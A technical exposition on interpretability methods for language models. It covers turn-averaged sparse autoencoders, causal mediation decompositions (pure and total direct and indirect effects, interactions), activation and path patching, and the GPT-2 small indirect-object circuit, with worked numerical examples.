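Another approach is to pool positions before looking for features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the residual stream over each turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and trains an SAE on the averages. Averaging preserves properties that affect many of a message's tokens, such as its topic or tone, but mostly removes details of individual tokens. In the paper's experiments with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each turn has about 128 active features, regardless of its length. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, a graph across four layers then has about 5,000 candidate nodes instead of 128,000.

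Turn-averaged features describe a message more completely than per-token features do, but they are less useful for telling messages apart. Der and colleagues had a language model judge which of two feature lists described a turn more completely, and the turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons. In another test, the judge used a list of features to pick the right message out of ten. It succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the strongest per-token features.

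The turn-averaged SAE cannot reconstruct individual tokens. Its error on them was 1.799, compared with 0.162 for the per-token SAE and 1 for a reconstruction of all zeros. Der and colleagues also trained a combined SAE on both tasks. It reconstructed nearly as well as each specialized SAE, but its features won at most 31.5% of the comparisons on completeness.

An edge between two turn-level features averages the estimated influence over every pair of source and target tokens. If the features belong to different turns, the influence must have passed through attention. The edge shows which turn it came from but not which token, and opposite effects from two tokens can cancel out. If both features belong to the same turn, the average combines influence within token positions and influence between them.

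Some analyses only need to identify the relevant passage. Der and colleagues wrote a 12-paragraph system prompt and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. Each question raised its paragraph's share of attribution by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points compared with a neutral question. Per-token features gave almost the same increases, so averaging lost little in this test.

Averaging helped more with a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense. In the turn-level graph, the ending led back to a feature for jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules), and from there to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. The per-token graph had no feature for such prompts. This is one conversation, though, and the researchers selected the relevant part of the graph by hand.

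### When one position is enough

After any layer, the residual stream at a position contains whatever attention has brought there. A researcher therefore needs only the vector at that position to find out whether a model represents the subject as plural at the last word, or whether a feature for harmful requests is active at the end of a prompt. To find out how the information got there, the researcher also has to look at earlier positions.

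Analysing one position at a time, or pooling positions, also takes much less compute. Kendiukhov completed the map of all 4,065 features in 17.7 hours on a laptop because each ablation covered a cell's whole gene list. Ablating the gene tokens separately would have required a run for every token where each feature was active.

Pooling can also suit the task. Marks and colleagues pool positions in a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography, where they aim to find and remove features that respond to gender. The classifier averages the residual stream over all tokens before it predicts, and a gender feature is unwanted wherever it appears in the text.

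The feature map of Droste and colleagues also loses nothing by staying within one position, because it covers only what an MLP does, and there is no attention between the MLP's output and the end of the layer. Removing an MLP feature therefore has only a direct effect on the residual stream at the end of the layer.

In 88.0% of the strong cases in Pythia-160M, neither source feature pointed in nearly the same direction as the target, so a search for similar directions would have missed them. The figure was 53.6% in Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates. However, their map starts from the feature already in the residual stream, so if attention brought that feature's information from an earlier token, the map cannot show which one.

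## Direct effects, indirect effects and their interaction

If a source and a target are at the same position, part of the source's effect on the target may travel along the residual stream and part through attention heads. Separating the two is a mediation problem, which statisticians and epidemiologists studied long before anyone applied it to language models. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the drug's total effect, including whatever the aspirin contributes. The aspirin is the mediator, the variable that carries the indirect effect.

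In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland defined direct and indirect effects in a way that also covers nonlinear cases, where the treatment and the mediator can modify each other's effects. Pearl restated the definitions using causal graphs and extended them to any chosen set of paths. In *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (2013), VanderWeele showed that the quantity researchers often treat as the indirect effect includes an interaction, and separated that interaction into its own term.

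### The definitions

Let the source have the value 0 at baseline and 1 after the change. M(0) and M(1) are the values that the mediator takes in response, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when the source is x and the mediator is m. In a transformer, the source might be a feature at position 7, the mediator the outputs of the attention heads in the next few layers, and Y the activation of a later feature. The total effect (TE) lets the mediator respond to the source:

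TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The simplest way to remove the mediator's contribution is to hold it at the same value m in both conditions. This gives the controlled direct effect (CDE):

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

The controlled direct effect is the effect of the treatment on the outcome when the mediator is held at a fixed value m. In a drug trial where aspirin use is the mediator, every patient would take the same dose of aspirin. In a transformer, the experimenter might set a head's output to zero in both runs. The effect can depend on m, so there is a controlled direct effect for each value the mediator can take.

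The pure direct effect (PDE) instead holds the mediator at the value it would have had if the source had not changed:

PDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Pearl finds the same idea in a 1996 American court ruling on employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race but nothing else had changed. The mediator here is the employee's qualifications, which stay as they actually were.

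The pure direct effect (PDE) can be zero even when the controlled direct effect (CDE) is positive. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The patient's PDE is zero because it is measured with aspirin at its untreated level, which is zero, while the CDE is positive if aspirin is held at an ordinary dose.

Indirect effects are harder to define. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect route, but there is no variable on the direct route to hold fixed, so the same trick can't isolate the indirect effect. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. The result is the pure indirect effect (PIE):

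PIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The PDE changes only the source and the PIE changes only the mediator. Their sum can differ from the total effect, because neither includes what happens when both change together. The mediated interaction (INT) makes up the difference:

INT = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

To prove that the three parts always add up to the total, start with the first two:

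PDE + PIE = Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(1)) − 2Y(0, M(0))

Adding INT cancels both mixed terms and one of the two baseline terms, which leaves Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). This is the total effect, so

TE = PDE + PIE + INT

The proof uses only algebra on four numbers. It doesn't depend on how the source and mediator produce the outcome, so it holds for a transformer no matter how nonlinear its layers are.

The total indirect effect (TIE) combines the last two parts. It is the effect of changing the mediator when the source has already changed:

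TIE = PIE + INT = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

### An example with four runs

Suppose that four runs of a model give these outputs:

| | Mediator at M(0) | Mediator at M(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Source at baseline | 0 | 3 |
| Source changed | 4 | 10 |

The total effect is 10. Changing only the source raises the output by 4 (the PDE), and changing only the mediator raises it by 3 (the PIE). The interaction is 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, and the TIE is 10 − 4 = 6.

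The interaction of 3 means that the source has a larger direct effect when the mediator has changed too. Changing the source adds 4 when the mediator is at M(0) and 7 when it is at M(1). The mediator's effect likewise grows from 3 to 6 when the source changes.

The same four runs therefore give a mediated share of 30% if it includes only the PIE, and 60% if it also includes the interaction. If the mediator is a set of attention heads, freezing them at their baseline outputs would remove 6 of the 10 units, so 60% of the effect depends on attention. Supplying the heads' changed outputs without changing the source would produce only 3 units, so attention alone can produce 30% of the effect.

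The interaction disappears if the source has no influence on the mediator, which is a reason to count it as mediated. But it also disappears if the source acts only through the mediator, so we have an equally good reason to count it as direct. Counting it as direct would make the direct share 70% instead of 40%.

The choice matters most when the effect is entirely interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the PDE and PIE are both zero even though the drug works. Its effect is 0% mediated by one convention and 100% by the other.

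Percentages make even less sense when the parts have opposite signs. The earlier numerical example, in which an attention head's contents and weights both changed, was also a mediation analysis with four runs, with the attention pattern as the mediator. The PDE was +3, the PIE was −1, the interaction was −1 and the total was +1, so the mediated share would be −100% without the interaction or −200% with it. In such cases it is better to report the parts themselves.

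The PDE can also contain some interaction. Suppose that the outcome follows the formula

Y = 4x + 3m + 3xm

where x is the source. If the mediator goes from 0 to 1, this gives the outputs in the table above. If the mediator goes from 1 to 2 instead, the PIE and INT are still 3 each, but the PDE rises from 4 to 7. The extra 3 comes from the source's interaction with the amount of mediator that was already present at baseline.

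A four-way decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* also attributes to VanderWeele, splits the PDE into a controlled direct effect at a chosen reference level of the mediator and a "reference interaction" for the difference between that level and M(0). When the mediator is aspirin, the obvious reference level is no aspirin. A head's output vector has no equally obvious reference level, and the split changes with the researcher's choice. The three-way decomposition needs only the two mediator values that the model produces.

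### Noising, denoising and a clash of names

Activation patching fits these definitions if the whole prompt is the source and the patched component is the mediator. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the counterfactual prompt as the baseline and the clean prompt as the change. Denoising runs the counterfactual prompt and inserts the component's clean activation, which produces Y(0, M(1)). Subtracting the output of the unpatched counterfactual run gives the PIE. Noising runs the clean prompt and inserts the counterfactual activation, which produces Y(1, M(0)). Subtracting this from the output of the unpatched clean run gives the TIE.

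Noising and denoising therefore measure effects that differ by exactly INT. In the hypothetical "Nobel Peace" model described earlier, denoising missed the head that copies "Nobel" because its PIE is zero, but noising found it because its TIE is the whole effect.

"Natural indirect effect" can refer to either the PIE or the TIE in the literature. Pearl's definition keeps the source at baseline, so it is the PIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele in using the term for the TIE, because noising is more common in practice, and they note the difference from Pearl in a footnote.

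| | PIE | TIE |
|---|---|---|
| Source held at | baseline | changed value |
| Experiment, if the counterfactual prompt is the baseline | denoising | noising |
| Value in the example | 3 | 6 |
| "Natural indirect effect" in | Pearl | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |

Some papers write only "indirect effect", without specifying PIE or TIE. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues define it by keeping the input at x and setting the mediator to another value, such as the one it would take for a second input x′. This measures the PIE if x is the baseline and the TIE if x′ is. To compare results from two papers, a reader therefore has to check which prompt the model ran on and which one supplied the patch.

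Choosing the clean prompt as the baseline reverses the correspondence, so that noising gives the PIE and denoising gives the TIE. In the example, the total effect becomes 0 − 10 = −10, the PDE becomes 3 − 10 = −7, and the PIE becomes 4 − 10 = −6. The interaction is still +3, since −7 − 6 + 3 = −10. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the PDE minus the PIE of the reverse change. With the corrupted prompt as the baseline, this gives 4 − (−6) = 10.

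The sign of the interaction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Starting from the counterfactual prompt, the separate changes add up to 7, and making both together yields 10. Starting from the clean prompt, the separate losses add up to 13, but the joint loss is only 10, because each separate loss includes the interaction and the sum counts it twice. When a joint ablation has a smaller effect than the separate ablations combined, as Kendiukhov found for related features in Geneformer, the parts may depend on each other rather than be interchangeable.

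The "direct" effect in ordinary activation patching includes every route from the prompt to the output that avoids the patched component, and most of those routes run through other attention heads. To learn whether an edge between two features is direct or attention-mediated, the researcher needs to narrow the source from the prompt to one feature and widen the mediator from the patched component to the output of every attention head between the two features. The outcome is then the activation of the target feature.

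This wider mediator removes the ambiguity for edges between positions. Suppose the source is at position 3 and the target at position 7. If all the attention outputs between them stay fixed, changing the source can't affect the target. The PDE and the interaction are therefore both zero, and the PIE, TIE and total effect are equal. An interaction is possible again if the mediator is only one of the heads, because the source can also affect the target through the other heads. If the source and target are at the same position, there can be an interaction even when the mediator includes every head, because later MLPs combine the signal on the residual stream with the signal from the heads.

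### Effects along chosen paths

One position may influence another through several heads in turn. A researcher can measure the influence along one such route with what Pearl calls a path-specific effect. The researcher selects a set of edges in the causal graph. Each node then receives the changed values of its inputs along the selected edges and the baseline values along all the others. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

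Suppose that a source x affects head A, and that a later head B receives both x and A's output. The target receives the outputs of both heads. To keep the arithmetic short, let each output be a single number:

A = 2x, B = A + x, target = B × (1 + A)

When x goes from 0 to 1, A becomes 2, B becomes 3 and the target rises from 0 to 9. To isolate the route from x through A and then B, we compute B from the new A and the old x, which gives B = 2. We then compute the target from this B and the old A, which gives 2 × (1 + 0) = 2. A needs two values in this calculation, 2 for B and 0 for the target, because keeping it at 0 everywhere would block the chosen route, and changing it to 2 everywhere would also include the direct route from A to the target.

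The other two routes have effects of 1 (from x directly to B and then to the target) and 0 (from x through A directly to the target). The three effects add up to 3, but the total effect is 9. The remaining 6 comes from interactions among the routes. The route through both heads thus accounts for 67% of the sum but only 22% of the total. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* warns about such shares because the sum of such path effects generally differs from the total effect.

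The number of possible definitions also grows with the number of routes. If the source could reach the target directly as well, there would be four routes. The effect of each route could then be measured in eight ways, because each of the other three could be at its baseline or its changed value. To get effects that add up to the total, the researcher can switch the routes on one after another and record the change at each step. But four routes can be switched on in 24 orders, which can divide the total differently. With one mediator there are only two orders. Switching on the direct route first gives the PDE and then the TIE, so the interaction counts as mediated, while switching on the mediated route first gives the PIE, and the interaction then counts as direct.

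### The recanting witness

Head A in the last example is what Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl called a recanting witness in a 2005 paper on path-specific effects. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states their criterion for direct and indirect effects as three conditions on a variable W. The source affects W along a selected path, W affects the outcome along a selected path, and W also affects the outcome along a path the researcher wants to exclude. The term "recanting" refers to W having to pass on its changed value along one path and its baseline value along another.

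In a clinical study, a recanting witness generally makes the effect impossible to estimate. Calculating it requires the values that W would take in the same person with and without treatment, and researchers observe only one of them. More patients would not help, since each patient reveals only one of the two values. The path-specific effect in Pearl's example, which has the same graph as the two heads above, can't be recovered from data even when the graph is fully known and there are no hidden common causes.

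Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component of a transformer. The stream just before an attention head affects later layers both through the head and around it. Isolating the head's effect would require giving the head the changed stream and every path around it the baseline stream. Those paths include the other heads in the layer, which receive the same stream. For an MLP, the bypass is the residual connection around it.

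When a head copies information from position 3 to position 7, the information also remains in the residual stream at position 3. Heads in later layers can read it there and copy it to position 7 too. If an experimenter blocks one head, the information may therefore still reach position 7 a few layers later.

### Both values in one run

Even the ordinary PDE and PIE are difficult to estimate for patients. To find the PDE, a doctor would have to treat a patient while keeping their aspirin intake at the level they would have chosen without treatment. Pearl explains that this would require testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely feasible.

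Randomized experiments can still recover an average PDE if we also assume that, among patients with the same background characteristics, the amount of aspirin a patient would take untreated is statistically independent of how that patient would respond to any given combination of drug and aspirin. In the simplest case, the average PDE is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each aspirin level is among untreated patients. If the drug's effect is 4 without aspirin and 7 with one dose, and 20% of untreated patients take one dose while the rest take none, the average PDE is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6. No experiment can fully verify the assumption, because it concerns what the same patient would do in two situations that can't both occur.

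A language model can process both prompts from the same starting state. The experimenter runs the baseline prompt and saves M(0), then runs the changed prompt and saves M(1). A third run uses the changed prompt with M(0) inserted, and a fourth uses the baseline prompt with M(1) inserted. These four runs supply every term in the decomposition. Apart from numerical rounding, the results are exact for that pair of prompts, so the experimenter can calculate the effects for a single example without a population, a randomized trial or an assumption about independence.

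The same procedure gives a recanting witness its two values. Denoising a head leaves the stream around it at its counterfactual value and inserts the output that the head computed from the clean stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the result, the PIE, is exactly the path-specific effect through the head with the bypass blocked. An experimenter can also pass one version of A's output to head B and another to the target, as the example with two heads required. Pearl suggested in 2001 that selecting a mechanism's inputs may be more fundamental to causation than setting its outputs. He had to imagine policies that would do this, such as a ban on asking job applicants about their gender, but in a neural network an experimenter can do it with a few lines of code.

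Running the experiment gives four outputs, but they don't determine whether INT belongs to the head or to the bypass. INT is zero only if the two changes have additive effects on the outcome. The mixed runs also combine activations from two prompts, and there may be no ordinary text that would put the model in that state. The calculated effect, though exact, may therefore describe behaviour that the model never shows in normal use.

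The choice of patch matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues disabled parts of the Mary-and-John circuit by replacing activations with their average over many prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that such an average is not the activation for any particular input, so the experiment defines neither a PIE nor an INT. If the average stays in place while the prompt changes, the experiment measures a controlled direct effect.

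### Gender bias in language models

The first major application of this framework to language models was a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). They argued that existing methods examined either a model's structure or its predictions, and that mediation analysis could connect the two. The source was a gendered change to the prompt, the outcome was a measure of the model's bias, and the mediators were individual neurons and attention heads. They used three datasets designed to measure how sensitive a model is to grammatical gender.

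Vig and colleagues changed a single pronoun, such as "she" to "he", in sentences from Winobias, where the pronoun refers to one of two people identified by their occupations. They divided the total effect of the change into a direct part and an indirect part that passed through the mediators. They found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network, where some components amplified the bias and others suppressed it.

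For the attention heads on Winobias, the indirect effect was about the same whether the source was at baseline or changed, so the PIE and TIE were nearly equal. The interaction was therefore close to zero, and the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues assumed no interaction, which was reasonable for this dataset because the two prompts in each pair were so similar, but the assumption doesn't hold in general. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by PIE and by TIE on a gender-bias task from the same study, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.60.

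## Separating direct from attention-mediated effects in a candidate circuit

A researcher who suspects that one feature or head influences a later one can use a handful of forward passes to measure how much of that influence is direct and how much passes through attention. The procedure below combines steps from several published methods.

### The procedure

1. Name the source, the target, their layers and positions, and the metric. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the Mary-and-John task, requires a sender and one or more receivers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, also require the researcher to specify the dataset and the measure of difference.
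2. Choose pairs of prompts that differ only in the information under study and have the same number of tokens. This is the token replacement that Zhang and Nanda used for activation patching.
3. Run both prompts and save the activations, as in any patching experiment. The baseline run supplies the attention outputs, and the counterfactual run supplies the source's new value.
4. Run the baseline prompt with the source changed. Hold every attention output between source and target at its baseline value, and let the MLPs recompute. The change in the target is the direct effect. This is the third of the four runs in Wang and colleagues' path patching.
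5. Run the baseline prompt with the source changed and everything after it recomputing, which gives the total effect, and save the attention outputs. Then run the baseline prompt with the source unchanged and those saved outputs in place. The change in the target is the pure indirect effect, which Pearl defined and Vig and colleagues brought to language models.
6. Subtract the direct and pure indirect effects from the total. The remainder is the interaction, which VanderWeele separated out and Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in transformers.
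7. Narrow the mediator to one head, then to one pair of positions, and then to the head's values or its attention pattern alone. Wang and colleagues patch queries, keys and values separately, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method to any set of paths.
8. Repeat the experiment with randomly chosen heads and with other counterfactual prompts, and calculate confidence intervals. The random-head control adapts one from Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, who compared edits along a learned direction with edits of the same size along random directions.

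Once the counterfactual prompt has supplied the source's new value, the measurements come from four runs of the baseline prompt:

| Run | Source | Attention outputs | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseline | baseline | starting point |
| 2 | changed | recomputed and saved | total effect |
| 3 | changed | held at run 1 | direct effect |
| 4 | baseline | taken from run 2 | pure indirect effect |

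The attention outputs in run 4 have to come from run 2, not from the counterfactual prompt. On the counterfactual prompt, the heads respond to every difference between the two prompts, so the researcher would attribute the effects of all those differences to the source.

Only the attention outputs at the target's position matter in runs 3 and 4, because outputs at other positions can reach the target only through later heads, whose outputs are already fixed. If the source is a feature, the researcher multiplies the change in its activation by its direction and adds the result to the residual stream, which leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

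The choice of metric can create an interaction. Suppose a target feature's activation is the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. The input starts at 0, and changing the source adds 2 to it through the residual stream and 3 through attention. The activation rises to 1 through the residual stream alone, 2 through attention alone, and 4 through both, so the direct effect is 1, the pure indirect effect is 2, and the interaction is 1. If the researcher measures the input instead, the effects are 2 and 3, which add up to the total of 5. This removes the interaction created by the threshold, but MLPs and normalization between the source and target can still create others.

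The prompt pair also determines which heads the experiment can find. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", where the probability that it continued with another number was 88.1%. When they replaced the output of head 5.6 (head 6 of layer 5, counting both from 0) with its output on a noisy prompt, the probability fell to 82.5%. When they instead used its output on a prompt containing a different number, the probability was 88.0%. They suspect that this head helps recognize that the token is a number. Pairs that swap one number for another exclude heads with this role, which suits a study of how the model uses the number's size.

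Trying several counterfactuals shows whether a conclusion depends on which one is used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task twice, once by pure indirect effect and once by total indirect effect. The rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

Related prompts should count as one unit when confidence intervals are computed. Shu built groups of prompts that shared names or words and resampled whole groups to estimate uncertainty. Resampling individual prompts would treat near-copies as independent evidence and make the intervals too narrow.

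### What the result means

If the source and target are at different positions, the direct effect in step 4 must be zero and the pure indirect effect in step 5 must equal the total effect. A discrepancy larger than rounding error means the code has a mistake, such as an attention output left unfrozen or an edit that also changed activations at the target's position.

The split therefore gives no new information about a cross-position edge, and step 7 becomes the main experiment. To test one head, the researcher gives it the changed source while all the other heads stay at baseline. The single-head effects may not add up to the total effect. For example, a signal from position 3 might reach position 7 through position 5, which takes two heads in a row, and a test that lets only one head respond would miss it.

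A head's output is a sum over positions, so the researcher can replace just the term for position 3. But if the source changes the key at position 3, the attention weights on other positions also change, and replacing this one term misses those changes. To separate effects through the values from effects through the attention pattern, the researcher changes one at a time and reports their interaction separately.

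If the source and target are at the same position, a large direct effect means that the signal stayed at that position, in the residual stream or through MLPs. Repeating step 4 with the MLP outputs also frozen can separate these two routes. A large pure indirect effect means that the source changed what the heads added at that position. Step 7 can then show whether the heads copied the source's signal or took in different content from other positions.

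The random-head control in step 8 applies to both cases. If three heads chosen at random from the same layers carry as much of the effect as the three proposed heads, the experiment has not identified a specific route. Shu similarly found, when testing directions, that random edits also passed through the attention layers selected for study. In one comparison, though, the learned direction stood out in all three models. After Shu removed a component of the activations, restoring it along the learned direction brought the output closer to its original value than restoring it along a random direction.

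### Path patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output everywhere it goes, whereas path patching replaces it only along chosen paths. In Wang and colleagues' version, the question is how a head h affects a receiver r, such as the query of a later head, without passing through any other head. The method takes four runs:

- Run A processes the new prompt and saves all activations.
- Run B processes the original prompt and saves all activations.
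- Run C processes the original prompt with h set to its output from run A and all other heads frozen at their outputs from run B. MLPs and normalization recompute. The researcher saves the value that r would now have.
- Run D processes the original prompt with r set to the value saved in run C. Everything after r recomputes, and the researcher measures the logit difference.

Run C measures the direct effect of h on r, as in step 4. Run D shows whether that change in r affects the model's answer. If r is the final residual stream, run C already gives the effect on the logits.

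A "direct" path in this method can include MLPs. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the task when they disabled any one MLP after the first, but failed when they disabled all of them. Some of the edges they report between heads may therefore depend on MLPs that their circuit does not show.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reverse the test. Instead of changing one path and looking for an effect, they list the paths they consider important, give every other path the counterfactual input, and check whether the behaviour survives. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the residual stream. Its output is

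f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the counterfactual input only to the first x, which passes through f₀ and then f₁. The network now computes f₀ twice, sending the counterfactual result to f₁ and the original result straight to the output. This allows f₀, the recanting witness, to take both values, and they show that the resulting output corresponds exactly to Pearl's path-specific effect.

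One test of the standard account of induction heads used a two-layer, attention-only model with two such heads. A score of 100% means the listed paths reproduce the model's loss on every example, and 0% means they do no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first hypothesized that, for values, the induction heads read only the embedding of the token they copy, directly from the residual stream. This hypothesis scored 64.1%. When they added the paths on which first-layer heads read that same token and wrote to its position, the score rose to 86.2%. The same addition for queries raised the score from 48.7% to 72.6%. In both cases the token and the receiver are at the same position, so a substantial part of the influence within one position passed through attention. The score does not divide the loss among paths, so the increases are not shares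 of the effect.

Keys depended on more than the previous token. The key score stayed almost unchanged, at 55.8%, when all the first-layer heads could read the previous token but nothing earlier. Restoring access to three recent tokens raised the combined hypothesis's score from 48.6% to 55.2%, which let the heads match a phrase of several tokens rather than a single one.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues next looked for tokens where the remaining paths failed, and found that one of the heads also favoured words that had occurred earlier even when the preceding words did not match. Adding the paths this behaviour requires brought the combined score to 73.5%, compared with 28.2% for the original account.

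A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient on the tested data, but the model may also use other paths. If five heads always support the same answer and any three are enough to produce it, the paths through any three score 100%, even though the model uses all five.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known use of path patching is the GPT-2 small circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. The model dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the circuit is mainly a historical reference case, though researchers still use it to test new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model is 79.7% accurate on this task. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, but they count only whether the model scored "Mary" higher than "John", so the lower figure probably reflects a stricter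 measure.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. The counterfactual prompts keep the template but use three different random names, so no name occurs twice and there is no obvious answer. They averaged each path's effect over more than 200 pairs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model can find the answer by listing the names, discarding the repeated one and giving the one that remains. The circuit has seven groups of heads:

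| Group | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after first "John" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | token after first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" |
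| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads | last token | varies by head |

Wang and colleagues found the groups by working backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits, which lowered the logit difference most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. On average, these name mover heads give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers applied each head's OV matrix to the residual stream at various names. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Patching the same path for heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

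Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They set aside the values, because these heads seem to copy whatever they attend to, and the keys, because "Mary" occurs too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. That left the query at the last token, so they patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Patching the paths from four heads caused a large drop in the logit difference. These are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

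The S-inhibition heads and the name movers both write at the last token, so the edge between them lies within one position. Path patching shows that an S-inhibition head's output can affect a name mover's query without passing through another head. No attention sublayer lies between heads 8.6 and 8.10 and the name movers in layer 9, so for these pairs there are no intermediate heads to freeze. The effect on the answer still depends on attention, because the new query changes which name the name mover copies. Freezing the name movers' attention patterns would therefore remove this route, even though its source and the output are at the same position.

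Wang and colleagues then asked what information the S-inhibition heads supply. It could be the name to avoid or the place where that name first occurred. They constructed sentences that reversed or randomized the name, reversed the position, or changed both, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The resulting logit differences were:

| Information about the name | Correct position | Reversed position |
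|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone made the model prefer "John", while reversing the name only halved the logit difference. In a simple additive model, position shifts the logit difference by 2.31 in either direction and the name shifts it by 0.99, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The position seems to be relative, because the logit difference hardly changed when Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John".

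The S-inhibition heads get this information through their values at the second "John". Duplicate token heads and induction heads write it there after attending to the first "John" or the token after it. Patching in the outputs of these duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions reproduced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name at the same positions reproduced less than 8%.

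The first "John" therefore affects the answer through a chain of heads, none of which has to copy that name to the output. One head records the repetition at the second "John", another moves the position information to the last token through its values, and a third uses that information in its query. The name movers' attention weights alone would show a strong link from the last token to "Mary" but not the rest of the chain.

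The circuit on its own keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, but it is less reliable when parts of it are missing. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with an initial logit difference of 3.56. Backup heads, which take over when other heads are removed, are one reason such gaps can arise.

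The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added a sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

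### Routing and values in three models

Shu's 2026 study compares GPT-2 small with two newer but still small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. In its binding task, each prompt assigns colours to two people and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them, as in "Lina wears red. Niko wears blue. Now Lina wears". In its syntax task, the model has to track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

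One of Shu's experiments resembles steps 4 to 7. The source is a direction in the activation at the queried name, halfway through the model, that encodes whether the two people have the same colour. The outcome, which Shu measures one position later, is how strongly the model favours the queried person's colour over the other person's. Shu made a very small change along the direction and blocked its effect on four late attention layers, two late MLPs, both or neither. This gives the contribution of each kind of path, in thousandths:

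| Path passes through | Qwen2.5 | Llama3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen attention layers only | +4.2 | −12.7 |
| Chosen MLPs only | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| Both | −0.6 | +6.0 |
| Neither | +4.2 | −0.7 |
| Total | +5.2 | −7.4 |

Each column adds up to its total, apart from rounding. In Llama3.2, the paths through the chosen attention layers alone have a negative effect, and paths that also pass through the chosen MLPs cancel about half of it. The intervals include zero for the "both" row in Qwen2.5 and the MLP row in Llama3.2.

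The "neither" row shows the effect of paths through attention layers that Shu did not block, not a direct effect, because the source and the outcome are at different positions and every path between them must pass through attention somewhere. In Qwen2.5, these paths contribute about as much as the chosen attention layers do.

Shu calculates the "both" row with the same alternating sum that defines the interaction. But for a very small change, products of two changes are negligible, so the sum measures the paths that pass through both sets.

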